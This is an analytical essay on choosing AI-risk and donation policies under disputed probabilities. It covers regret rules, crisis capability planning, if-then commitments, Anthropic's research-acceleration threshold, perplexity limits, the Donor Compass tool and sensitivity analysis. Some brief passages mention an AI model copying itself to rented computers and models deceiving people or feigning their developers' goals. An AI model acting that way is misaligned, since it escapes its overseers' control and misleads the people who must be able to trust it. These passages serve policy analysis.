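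Dutch water planners developed a related method, adaptive pathways, partly because new climate scenarios in 2006 had forced them to update every plan based on the old ones. They now begin with the conditions under which a measure stops working. A dike built for one metre of sea-level rise stops working at one metre, whether the sea reaches that level in 2060 or 2140, so people who disagree about the date can still agree on the dike's limit. The planners map which measures could follow the dike, avoid early choices that would rule out later ones, and monitor sea level so they can start the next measure in time.

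The monitoring has to give a signal well before the dike fails, because a replacement takes years to build. AI planners have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose a company wants stronger security before its models can do hacking jobs that take an expert 160 hours, and the security takes a year to build. If the length of job that models can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the company must start building when models can do 20-hour jobs. But if the doubling time is really three months, the eightfold growth takes nine months and the security arrives three months late. So even if the company doesn't need to forecast when models will reach 20 hours, it still has to forecast how fast they will improve afterwards.

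### Choosing by regret

Once analysts have scores for each policy in each future, they need a decision rule that works without probabilities. A common choice is to minimise the largest regret. The regret of action a in scenario s is the gap between its value there, v(a, s), and the value of the best available action:

regret(a, s) = max over b of v(b, s) − v(a, s)

The rule finds each action's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the action for which it is smallest.

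The Longterm Wiki's table, which a language model wrote, gives nine interventions a multiplier in each of four scenarios. If a user assigns each scenario a probability of 25%, lab safety standards have the highest average multiplier, at 6.25. To apply the regret rule, the user subtracts each intervention's multiplier from the highest one in the same scenario, then picks the intervention whose largest gap is smallest. That is interpretability, which is research into how AI systems work internally. Its largest gap is 6, compared with 7 for lab standards. The same table therefore leads to different recommendations depending on the rule.

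The two rules are closely related. The best multiplier in a scenario is the same whichever intervention the user is considering, so the intervention with the highest average multiplier also has the lowest average regret. Lab standards have the lowest average regret, while interpretability has the lowest regret in its worst scenario. A user who thinks the scenario behind the 7 is very unlikely has little reason to base the choice on it.

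An invented example with three options makes the weaknesses of the regret rule easier to see.

| Option | Value if AI comes soon | Value if AI comes later | Average | Regret if soon | Regret if later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixed programme | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Training researchers | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret rule recommends the mixed programme to everyone. Under expected value, that programme is best only for people whose credence in "soon" is between 37.5% and 44%. So the rule doesn't avoid probabilities entirely, because its advice to everyone is the advice that suits people in that range.

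The recommendation also depends on an option that nobody picks. If training researchers weren't available, the best value in the "later" scenario would be 6, and the largest regret of the emergency rules would fall to 4, less than that of the mixed programme. A tool's builder can therefore change the advice by adding or removing an unpopular option. The rule also still needs a common unit. If a point in the "soon" column represents twice as much good as a point in the "later" column, the mixed programme's largest regret rises to 10 and the emergency rules are again the better choice. The wiki's columns may not share a unit, so interpretability's one-point advantage is fragile.

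Analysts who use robust decision making often prefer to count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some limit, since this keeps a single bad future from determining the choice. With a limit of 5, the mixed programme passes in both scenarios and wins, but with a limit of 4, each of the three options passes in only one, so they tie.

### Preparing for AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to government planning. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues instead ask what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises. For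 example, planners can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the machines switched off. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

The team collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they looked for a scenario to fit every combination of three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated government capabilities in each scenario on whether they would help, whether the government could use them without preparation, whether anything could replace them, how effective they would be and what harm they would do to others.

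Most of the decision rules the team tried ranked capabilities in nearly the same order, with the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries at the top. If that result held up, a government could start building both before settling its attitude to risk. But one rule, which counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis, gave a different ranking. Containing a deployed AI system came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

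This is a pilot, and the team treats its rankings as tentative. The team members themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it appears. Four of the five rules require a capability to be at least moderately effective and differ only in the conditions they add, so they were likely to favour the same capabilities. The fifth rule, which disagreed, requires a higher level of effectiveness.

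Mengesha and colleagues also don't include triggers for when a government should start paying for the expensive capabilities their method recommends.

### Agreeing on what to do if something happens

Conditional commitments fill that gap. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. In his main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from determined users, and would have to store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

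Karnofsky argues that this can appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever arrive, because the doubters expect to pay for little more than testing. If, for illustration, the protections cost 100 units and the tests cost 1, the doubters would expect to pay little more than 1 unit.

| Person's credence that models will reach X | Cost of protections now | Expected cost of the commitment | Expected cost if the test also gives a false alarm 10% of the time |
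|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 51 | 56 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 11.9 |

The doubter's expected cost falls from 100 to 2, which may be low enough to accept. Both people still have to agree that the protections would be worth 100 units if a model did reach X. They also have to trust the test, since a 10% false alarm rate raises the doubter's expected cost about sixfold but the other person's by only about a tenth.

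False alarms are hard to avoid. The ideal test would give determined amateurs a laboratory and the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but that would be too dangerous to allow. Evaluators mostly use more practical tests that are easier for the model than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections start when tests suggest the capability is near. A wide buffer burdens the doubter more and a narrow one worries everybody else, so the two sides can disagree again, this time about how wide the buffer should be.

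A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, for instance a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. It expresses what people care about more directly than a capability trigger does, but somebody still has to estimate the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that any such estimate is a guess. A practical compromise is to use the acceptable risk to decide where to set the capability trigger, and then test only for the capability. This still requires a guess, but people make it once, in advance, instead of at every release.

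Companies that make commitments separately may still lack a joint plan. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that companies' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and hardly cover how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The paper supports this with experiments in which groups could avert a climate disaster by contributing enough money, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough.

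For example, suppose ten players will each lose 20 units unless the group contributes 100. If the others have paid 90, the last player should pay 10 to avoid losing 20. But if the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 2 units to the group but only 0.2 to the person paying, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute.

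Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios, including what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would reduce doubt about what others will do, and with an agreed trigger everyone would know exactly when to act. But the danger might begin before or after that point, and a company could file a plan it had no intention of following.

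### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On November 10, 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the documentation is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

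The company had a good reason not to wait, since preparations take time, as in the security example, and a trigger based only on observation can come too late. But conditional commitments were meant to remove the need to agree on a forecast, and this trigger was itself a forecast, made by the company that the threshold is supposed to constrain.

Relying on observation wouldn't have ended the disagreement. Five days before the filing, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as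 before. That is close to the threshold, where small differences in measurement matter most. METR also reports that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because it said this could help competitors, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy that took effect between February 2026 (version 3.0) and July 2026 (version 3.4). According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 made any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic could verify. This condition protects a company from losing ground by acting alone, but if every company adopts it, none will slow down first.

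The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to the triggers that people would have written in 2020. One trigger might have been a model that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. People in 2020 knew less about which warning signs matter, and some of their triggers might have been poor. Still, the exercise is a useful check on whether companies improved a threshold or moved it because they were about to reach it.

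### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure was perplexity, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

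perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower scores, so an agreed limit would be a minimum score. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number and takes little computation.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Part of the problem is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. Suppose the values of −ln p for a passage add up to 50. The model's perplexity is e² = 7.4 if it divides the passage into 25 pieces,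 but e^2.5 = 12.2 if it makes the same predictions in 20 larger pieces. A company close to the limit could therefore appear further from it without making its model any less capable. Measuring per character instead of per piece would fix this.

Kaplan's other concern is harder to fix. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from its successes. This can make a model much more capable at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Adding tests of task performance would measure those gains, but the companies would then have to agree on the tasks as well.

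### Whether the disputed judgments come back

Critics can object that people using these methods still have to choose the scenarios, the definition of failure and the trigger, and that their disagreements about probability will reappear in those choices. The history of disaster planning supports this objection. The US government once used 15 scenarios to decide which emergency capabilities it needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Weighting them equally gives terrorism 80% of the total, without anyone having argued that it is four times as important as all other disasters combined. Mengesha and colleagues accept the point about their own scenarios, and describe leaving them unweighted as "a stance and not neutrality". Mengesha also warns that companies might try to narrow the registry's scenarios and officials might try to expand them.

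Defenders can reply that these choices are easier to agree on than a probability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers write down how they framed a decision and why, which at least gives opponents something specific to challenge. If one group fears a cyberattack and another fears a coup, a planner can also include both scenarios, whereas a single probability can't be both 0.12% and 20%. The dispute over perplexity is encouraging because OpenAI and Anthropic can compare the measure with other tests of their models, but no similar comparison would show whose P(doom) is right.

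Triggers are a harder case. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Agreement is easiest when a threshold lies far from the disputed range. For example, the British government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned forecasters' estimate comes to roughly 1 in 340 a year and the sceptics' to roughly 1 in 60,000, so both groups put it above the threshold. But the assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so a forecaster who expects the danger later would still exclude it.

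## How do contested assumptions enter advice that looks neutral?

Many details in decision tools look administrative but restrict the advice, like the two-year limit in the British risk assessment. Most of the examples below come from Donor Compass because Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions and answers critics in public. Builders who disclose less may have made worse choices that nobody can document.

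### The funds on the list

Donor Compass can recommend only the eight funds in its model. Two work on global health, three on animal welfare and three on catastrophic risks, and only one of those last three works on AI. Rethink Priorities chose funds whose grants it trusted and whose cost-effectiveness it could estimate, and gave priority to those that early users were likely considering. These criteria are sensible, but they favour work that somebody has already measured in fields the team already knows. The model does not yet cover climate change, the protection of democracy or research on how to give better.

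The team warns that a fund's absence is no judgment on its quality. But a user who looks only at the percentages can't tell an excluded fund from one that scored badly, because both get nothing. The legal bar on political giving also removes options regardless of how effective they are. A donor can still pay for lobbying on AI rules through the funds, but can't get advice on helping to elect the legislators who would vote on those rules.

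One commenter asked whether the tool could recommend research that would reduce the uncertainties in the model, such as how to compare welfare across species. Rethink Priorities replied that the tool doesn't yet include such research. For someone unsure how to answer the quiz, it might be the best thing to fund.

The number of funds in each field also affects how the budget is divided, because each fund has its own curve of diminishing returns. Suppose an AI fund and an animal fund have equal scores and identical curves, so they split the budget equally. If the tool's builder adds a second animal fund with the same score and curve, animal welfare gets two-thirds of the budget. That is correct if the new fund would pay for different projects, but if it would pay for the same ones, the tool is counting one opportunity twice. Rethink Priorities plans to assess more funds, including another for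 AI safety, so AI's share could rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### The answers on offer

The quiz has four preset answers on how much animals matter. A commenter pointed out that animals count for nothing under the lowest answer, while a shrimp counts for 0.1% of a human under the next one. The commenter thought it reasonable to weight animals by their number of neurons, which would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human. That is a thousand times less than the quiz's lowest nonzero option.

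Suppose a project spares 1,000 shrimp one year of suffering each for every dollar spent. That is a billion shrimp for $1 million, compared with GiveWell's score of 20,024 per $1 million in the earlier example.

| Weight of a shrimp, compared with a human | Project's score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest answer) | 0 | GiveWell |
| 0.0001% (neuron count) | 1,000 | GiveWell, by 20 times |
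| 0.1% (next answer) | 1,000,000 | Shrimp project, by 50 times |

The switching point is about 0.002%, which lies between the two answers. Someone who weights shrimp by neurons gets the wrong ranking if they choose the lowest answer that gives animals any weight, and can get the right one only by choosing an answer they reject.

Marcus A. Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, replied that the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers and might adjust it again. He suggested that people with detailed views on animals use the advanced mode. Users can also open an answer in the quiz and edit its weights. The commenter argued that the preset answers should still cover the range of reasonable disagreement. That seems right, because a user who hasn't studied the subject will probably assume that they do.

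### A default of 40%

Rethink Priorities recommends that most donors use its default allocation instead of making these choices themselves. At launch, that allocation combined 14 worldviews. Five of them, together holding 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. According to one commenter, the defaults put 60% credence in consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions only by their results.

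The launch defaults also cut the score of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the effects of AI. When a commenter asked where the 40% came from, Davis answered that it was "not based on a rigorous underlying model". He had based it on his own judgment and on informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories. He hoped to replace it with a figure from a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers.

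His openness is to his credit, but the meaning of the figure was also unclear. In the launch announcement, the discount was the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. Davis wrote that it also covered the chance that AI would make a charity's work less useful without any catastrophe. A user who puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% and expects charities to be unaffected otherwise should enter 40%. A user who puts it at 10% but expects charities to lose a third of their value if it doesn't happen should also enter 40%, because the expected remaining value is 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%. The tool therefore treats these users alike despite their very different P(doom)s.

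Builders can also choose defaults for their effect on the user. Sanjay describes the weights in SoGive's tool for donors as a compromise between what the team considered "theoretically correct" and pragmatism. The team thinks most people's moral weights imply giving heavily to animal causes, but found that most donors aren't ready to accept that straight away. This is defensible, since advice helps nobody if the donor rejects it. But a donor who believes the tool shows what their values imply is getting a milder answer, one the builder expects donors to accept. SoGive does encourage major donors to get help with setting their own weights.

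### A question with three readings

The launch quiz had users set the AI discount by answering "How much priority should reducing existential risk from AI receive over other causes?" on a slider, where 0% meant no adjustment and 100% meant that only AI work counted. One early user said the question had baffled them and a colleague. A quick reader might take 0% to mean that AI risk doesn't matter, and the user couldn't work out what 20% or 50% would mean.

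A person could set the slider to 30% because they want 30% of their money to go to AI safety, because their P(doom) is 30%, or because they expect AI to make other charities 30% less useful. Only the last two readings fit the calculation. Someone who wanted to give 30% to AI safety might see the AI fund get almost nothing without knowing why.

The same user found the question about risk unclear. Choosing one end of its scale meant wanting to avoid both doing harm and betting on very unlikely successes. Some people want only one of these. A donor might fund a long shot but refuse anything that could backfire. The Dutch voting experiments found that wording can change people's answers even when the question is clear. Here the wording also left users unsure what effect their answers would have.

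### One dangerous period, then safety

Some assumptions never appear as questions in the quiz. For example, the catastrophic-risk funds' enormous scores depend on the assumption that today's high extinction risk is temporary, which philosophers call the "time of perils" hypothesis.

Let r₀ be the risk of extinction this century and r₁ the risk in each later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r₁ centuries in all, counting this one. Removing a share f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r₀, so the expected gain, in centuries, is:

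f × r₀ ÷ r₁

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected gain from removing 1% of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 year |
| 50% | 50% | 1 year |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 years |

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if existential risk never falls, a temporary reduction is worth no more when the risk is 50% than when it is 10%, because a more dangerous world will probably end soon afterwards anyway. Someone who expects AI to be a permanent danger therefore has less reason to fund temporary protection than someone who expects the danger to pass.

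Dropping the assumption wouldn't necessarily change where the money goes. If the risk is constant and the population is 10 billion, each extra year humanity survives adds 10 billion years of life. Ignoring discount factors, a fund would then match GiveWell's 20,024 if $1 million removed one 50-millionth of this century's extinction risk. Someone could believe that a good biosecurity fund does this. But the scores would no longer be large enough for every discount factor above zero to give the same answer, so the user's other opinions would start to affect the recommendation.

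Rethink Priorities calls its "time of perils" assumption a weakness, since the risk might instead stay flat, or rise and fall many times. It made the assumption partly to keep the calculation manageable, and partly to represent the field in a way that people who work on catastrophic risks would consider fair. But those people chose their field partly because they believe assumptions like this one. A model that takes each field's assumptions from its own members will favor fields whose members are optimistic about what their work achieves.

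A tool may give no estimate for effects that lack an established literature. One commenter calculated that campaigns against cages for hens, by changing farmland, affect ants and termites in the soil far more than they affect the hens, but didn't know whether the insects would be better or worse off. Rethink Priorities replied that it had no framework for handling such side effects evenly across all funds, whereas researchers had already modelled extinction and broadly agreed that preventing it would be good. The commenter found it odd to include effects 500 years away and leave out the insects. Both sets of effects are very uncertain.

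### Why a higher AI discount barely helped AI

A user who comes to think that AI is more dangerous would expect the tool to recommend more money for AI safety, and perhaps also for biosecurity, since AI could help someone create a pandemic. At launch, raising the discount did not have these effects. Davis reported that raising it from 40% to 90% sent little more to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks.

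The discount left the AI fund's score unchanged. Under the upside-sceptical profile in Rethink Priorities' walkthrough, that score is far below zero, so the fund still ranks below GiveWell after a 90% discount. The discount can help the fund only under worldviews that already give it a positive score.

The total for catastrophic risks must have fallen because of the way the model combines worldviews. Davis mentioned this as a factor, but thought the total probably fell because the discount also applied to the biosecurity and nuclear funds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the discount cut the global health and animal funds by the same percentage. Within any one worldview, biosecurity therefore did no worse relative to those funds than before.

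Suppose two worldviews that care about catastrophic risks have credences of 30% and 25%, a worldview that favours animals has 45%, and all the money goes to the fund with the most credence behind it. At first, both catastrophic-risk worldviews favour biosecurity, which wins by 55% to 45%. A higher discount then leads the 30% worldview to switch to the AI fund. Animal welfare now wins with 45%, against 30% for AI and 25% for biosecurity, so one worldview's switch to AI has moved all the money away from catastrophic risks.

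Davis agreed that biosecurity and nuclear work might need a different discount. He noted that some AI catastrophes would involve biological weapons, and that stocks of protective equipment would help against those too. The November version has separate AI multipliers, so a user can set biosecurity at 1.5 and a fund whose plans AI would make obsolete at 0.5. The old default would have cut both to 0.6.

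The new version settles other questions about AI in advance. Rethink Priorities lists AI's effect on each fund as an input that is the same for every worldview. The worldviews behind the default allocation can therefore differ on animals, risk and the distant future, but not on how AI will change a charity's work. The team also has to divide the total extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and says small changes in the division can move significant parts of the budget. A pandemic that someone designed with AI could reasonably count as either an AI risk or a biological one.

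### One number per option

The model compares funds by reducing each one to a single score for each worldview. This suits consequentialism much better than duty-based ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

Suppose a project would greatly help 1,000 people by wronging 10 others. Someone who believes it is never right to wrong a few people to benefit many would reject it. Donor Compass's closest setting to this belief multiplies harms by five. If each person gains or loses one unit, the project scores 1,000 − 5 × 10 = 950 and looks excellent. A multiplier above 100 would make the tool reject the project, but it would also reject a vaccination programme that helped 1,000 people and accidentally injured 10, because the score reflects the size of the harm and ignores how it comes about, which is what the person objects to.

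One commenter preferred the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several separate duties, such as keeping promises and repairing wrongs they have done, and must weigh them by judgment. The reply was that the commenter could hopefully represent this theory in the advanced mode. That would be difficult because a fund's score doesn't depend on who is giving, whereas a donor whose family fortune came from a polluting factory may feel a special duty to the people it made ill.

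Rethink Priorities acknowledges the problem. It says that its versions of such theories stand in for the theories' recommendations but don't model the reasoning behind them, and that the method is meant for people who broadly accept a quantitative approach. That restriction is fair, but it means the tool can't help a donor decide whether to accept the approach.

### Who built it

After the launch, a commenter praised the work but argued that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needed a more balanced team. He had asked Claude to rank the interests of the researchers on the team's web page. By that count, half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He also wanted the organisation to disclose more of its connections, such as Davis's earlier role as a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, one of the eight funds.

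Davis replied that he didn't consider any organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this was why it published its assumptions. He said that the researchers on the list weren't the main contributors and that the project's leader had begun her career in global health. He also said that Claude couldn't see unpublished work. People from each field had accused the team of favouring the others. He asked critics to point to specific choices they thought were wrong.

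His request is reasonable, but it wouldn't reveal the kind of bias the commenter had in mind. Suppose an estimate is the product of ten judgment calls, each easy to defend but 10% too high. The result would be about 2.6 times the correct value (1.1¹⁰). The estimate of hens helped per dollar, described earlier, involved several judgment calls, but counting the staff's past jobs can't establish that they leaned in the same direction. Only a second team making the same estimates independently could do that, and Davis has said he wishes other groups would build rival models.

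Coefficient Giving has both made grants to Rethink Priorities and paid it for research. GiveWell has also paid it for research, while the Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund have given it grants. These organisations run seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio. Rethink Priorities says that none of them took part in choosing the funds and that it estimates the funds' cost-effectiveness independently. Because the ties cover all three fields, they give little reason to suspect that it favours one field over another. They give more reason to ask how other funds, run by organisations without such ties, would have fared.

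### The precedent in climate economics

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, concluded that the world should make deep cuts in emissions at once. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate and the economy, favoured starting with modest cuts and tightening them later. They disagreed mainly about the discount rate r, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits lose weight. A standard formula is:

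r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth in consumption per person. The table applies each economist's assumptions to $1 million of climate damage 100 years from now.

| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
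| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

If preventing the damage would cost $50,000 now, paying is worthwhile at any discount rate below 3.0%. Stern's rate is below that threshold and Nordhaus's is above it, so Stern and Nordhaus could agree completely about the climate and still give opposite advice.

Neither rate is a mistake. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, and his 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity doesn't survive. It implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century, so the best-known climate report of its time already included an estimate of existential risk. Nordhaus wanted a rate in line with the returns people require on other investments. In *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007), he put Stern's discounting into his own model, and the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon.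 He also calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, the world should give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent a loss of 0.1% of each year's consumption from 2200 onward.

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck reached a harsher conclusion about all such models, calling them "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that the discount rate was arbitrary but had a huge effect on the results, that the formulas linking temperature to economic damage had no real basis, and that the models provided no information about the chance of a catastrophe. He thought they created a false impression of knowledge and precision. His complaint about the damage formulas applies at least as strongly to models of AI risk, such as Jones's curve for how spending reduces the chance of extinction.

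*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), by the Stanford modeller John Weyant, argues that these models have given policymakers useful insights even though their numbers are uncertain. Governments also can't avoid this uncertainty by refusing to choose a number. In 2007, a US appeals court rejected fuel economy standards because regulators had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

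Pindyck instead asked experts how likely extreme outcomes were and how much emissions would have to fall to avoid them. Their answers implied a cost of $200 or more per ton of carbon dioxide, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts. This approach avoids the unsupported damage formulas, but the result still depends on which experts he counted and on a discount rate.

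Later US policy supports both sides. Under Donald Trump's first administration, official estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fell to between $1 and $7, because officials counted only damage within the US and used discount rates of up to 7%. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency published an estimate of $190 at a 2% discount rate, along with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, so readers could see how much the rate mattered. Yet a regulator could still pick whichever defensible assumptions suited the government's policy and present the result as a technical finding.

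### Whether disclosure is enough

Rethink Priorities argues that explicit models make it harder to fudge a result, because once the numbers and formulas are set, people have to accept the result they produce. But a team can still revise its inputs before then, and it has more reason to look for one to reconsider when it dislikes an early result. It will usually find one that deserves reconsidering. Readers see only the final inputs, not the ones the team tried and dropped.

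Disclosure still helps, because readers can check what a builder has written down. According to the same page, with hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on the model. But 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000, and justifying $1 million would take a 0.5% improvement. The number makes the claim sound more authoritative, but it also lets readers refute it, which they couldn't have done if the claim had been only that "even a tiny improvement would be worth it".

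A post on GiveWell's blog distinguishes using a model to explore ideas from using it to choose what to do. Its author thinks explicit step-by-step reasoning is very useful for generating ideas and exposing assumptions, partly because it lets an extreme factor lead to a surprising conclusion. For choosing what to do, the author prefers to weigh several perspectives without letting any one dominate. Donor Compass tries to do both by running an explicit model under many worldviews and then limiting how much influence each has. But all of its worldviews use the same list of funds and the same estimates of what those funds achieve, so combining them doesn't protect against errors in the list or the estimates.

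Rethink Priorities accepts that a single allocation can look more certain than it is, and says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible. It publishes one anyway because a fund can't work out where to send each dollar from a range. That is a good reason for a fund to choose one allocation, but a weaker reason to show a donor only one, since the donor could choose among several.

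Publishing a tool's assumptions helps the people who read them. Commenters were able to find the missing answer and question the 40% because the Donor Compass team had published enough detail. But a donor who accepts the default allocation, as the team advises most donors to do, is trusting the team's judgment much as they would trust an adviser who showed no calculations. For that donor, the published assumptions are useful mainly if somebody else has checked them. Climate economists had rivals with their own models and every reason to look for mistakes, whereas Donor Compass has so far had to rely mostly on commenters.

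## How can a tool's advice be tested?

Anyone who can change a tool's settings can start checking it with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's inputs or structure to see how much the output changes. This doesn't require a rival model. The simplest version takes a few minutes, but harder ones usually need the builder's help.

### One input at a time

In the simplest test, the user varies one input, holds the others fixed, and finds the value at which the advice changes. If this switching point lies outside the range the user considers plausible, uncertainty about that input alone can't change the advice.

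The action from the earlier examples costs 10 units and removes a share r of a risk p of losing 1,000. A user who starts with p = 2% and r = 5% should not act, because the action would lose 9 units on balance. If the other value stays fixed, the switching point is 20% for p and 50% for r. If the user thinks p could be as high as 18% and r as high as 45%, neither reaches its switching point, so the advice looks safe.

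| Net gain from acting | r = 5% | r = 45% |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2% | −9 | −1 |
| p = 18% | −1 | +71 |

The test leaves out the bottom right corner, where both inputs are high and acting gains 71 units. If the four combinations are equally likely, acting gains 15 units on average, so the user should act after all. The test misses an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Raising p from 2% to 18% adds 8 units if r is 5% but 72 units if r is 45%.

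Starting from the middle of both ranges would have exposed the problem here, because the switching points would have been 4% for p and 10% for r. But the test covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, all the points it checks from the centre lie within a circle that fills 79% of the square of possible values. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space.

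Donor Compass has an interaction of this kind. Rethink Priorities told a commenter that giving the distant future more weight usually makes a catastrophic-risk fund look much better, but can make it look worse if the donor is highly risk-averse and the fund might make extinction more likely. Testing that weight under one risk profile therefore shows little about its effect under another. Rethink Priorities (2023) also found that, even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, which a test that changes one input at a time can't find.

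### All the inputs together

A better test is to vary every uncertain input at once, over thousands of runs, and calculate how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) use a borrowed comparison to explain that changing one input at a time is as inadequate as testing a scaffold made of several stairs by shaking one stair at a time.

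The usual measure is the Sobol index. To calculate it for one input, the analyst holds that input at each of its possible values and averages the output over all the others. If those averages differ a lot, the input matters. The index compares their variance with the variance of the output as a whole:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y given Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the output and Xᵢ is the input. In the table, the average gain is −5 when p is 2% and +35 when p is 18%. Those two averages have a variance of 400, and the four results have a variance of 1,056, so p explains 38% of the variation. The same calculation gives 38% for r. The remaining 24% comes from the interaction between p and r.

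The indices depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. Suppose the analyst is too confident about how well the action works and varies r only between 24% and 26%. P(doom) then explains more than 99% of the variation and r about 0.2%. Users would conclude that they should concentrate on P(doom), even though the analysis hadn't seriously tested r.

For Donor Compass, each fund's share of the budget would be a more useful output to measure than the raw scores, because the donor acts on the shares. If an analyst used the raw scores, a few results of around 10³¹ would account for nearly all the variance.

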